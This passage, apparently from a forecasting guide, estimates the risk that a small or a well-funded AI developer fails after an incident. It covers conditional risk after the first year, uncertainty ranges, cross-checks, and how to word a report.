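The AI developers that failed did so after the first year, so this example assumes that only 5 points of the small developer's 24.7 percent risk fall in that year. If the developer survives those 12 months, its remaining risk is 19.7 / 95, or about 21 percent, only 4 points lower than at the start.

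### Reporting a range

The inputs are far too uncertain to support a figure as precise as 24.7 percent. A rough range for the small developer is 16 to 44 percent, which comes from halving all three chances of failure, with none allowed below the baseline, and then doubling them, with none allowed above 100 percent. The same changes give a range of 2 to 7 percent for the well-funded developer. These ranges keep the severity shares fixed, so they are too narrow if the forecaster has misjudged how often an incident becomes a catastrophe.

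If a cross-check falls outside the range, the forecaster should find out why before changing anything. The other method may cover a different time period, count defaults that are not failures, or include a risk premium. If none of these explains the gap, the forecaster should widen the range.

A usable report states the time window, the definition of failure, the baseline risk and the evidence that would change the estimate. For the small developer, it might read: "The developer has about a 25 percent chance of losing its independence within 24 months of the incident, with a plausible range of 16 to 44 percent. Without the incident, the chance would be about 12 percent. A confirmed death would raise the estimate to about 60 percent, and a completed funding round would lower it."
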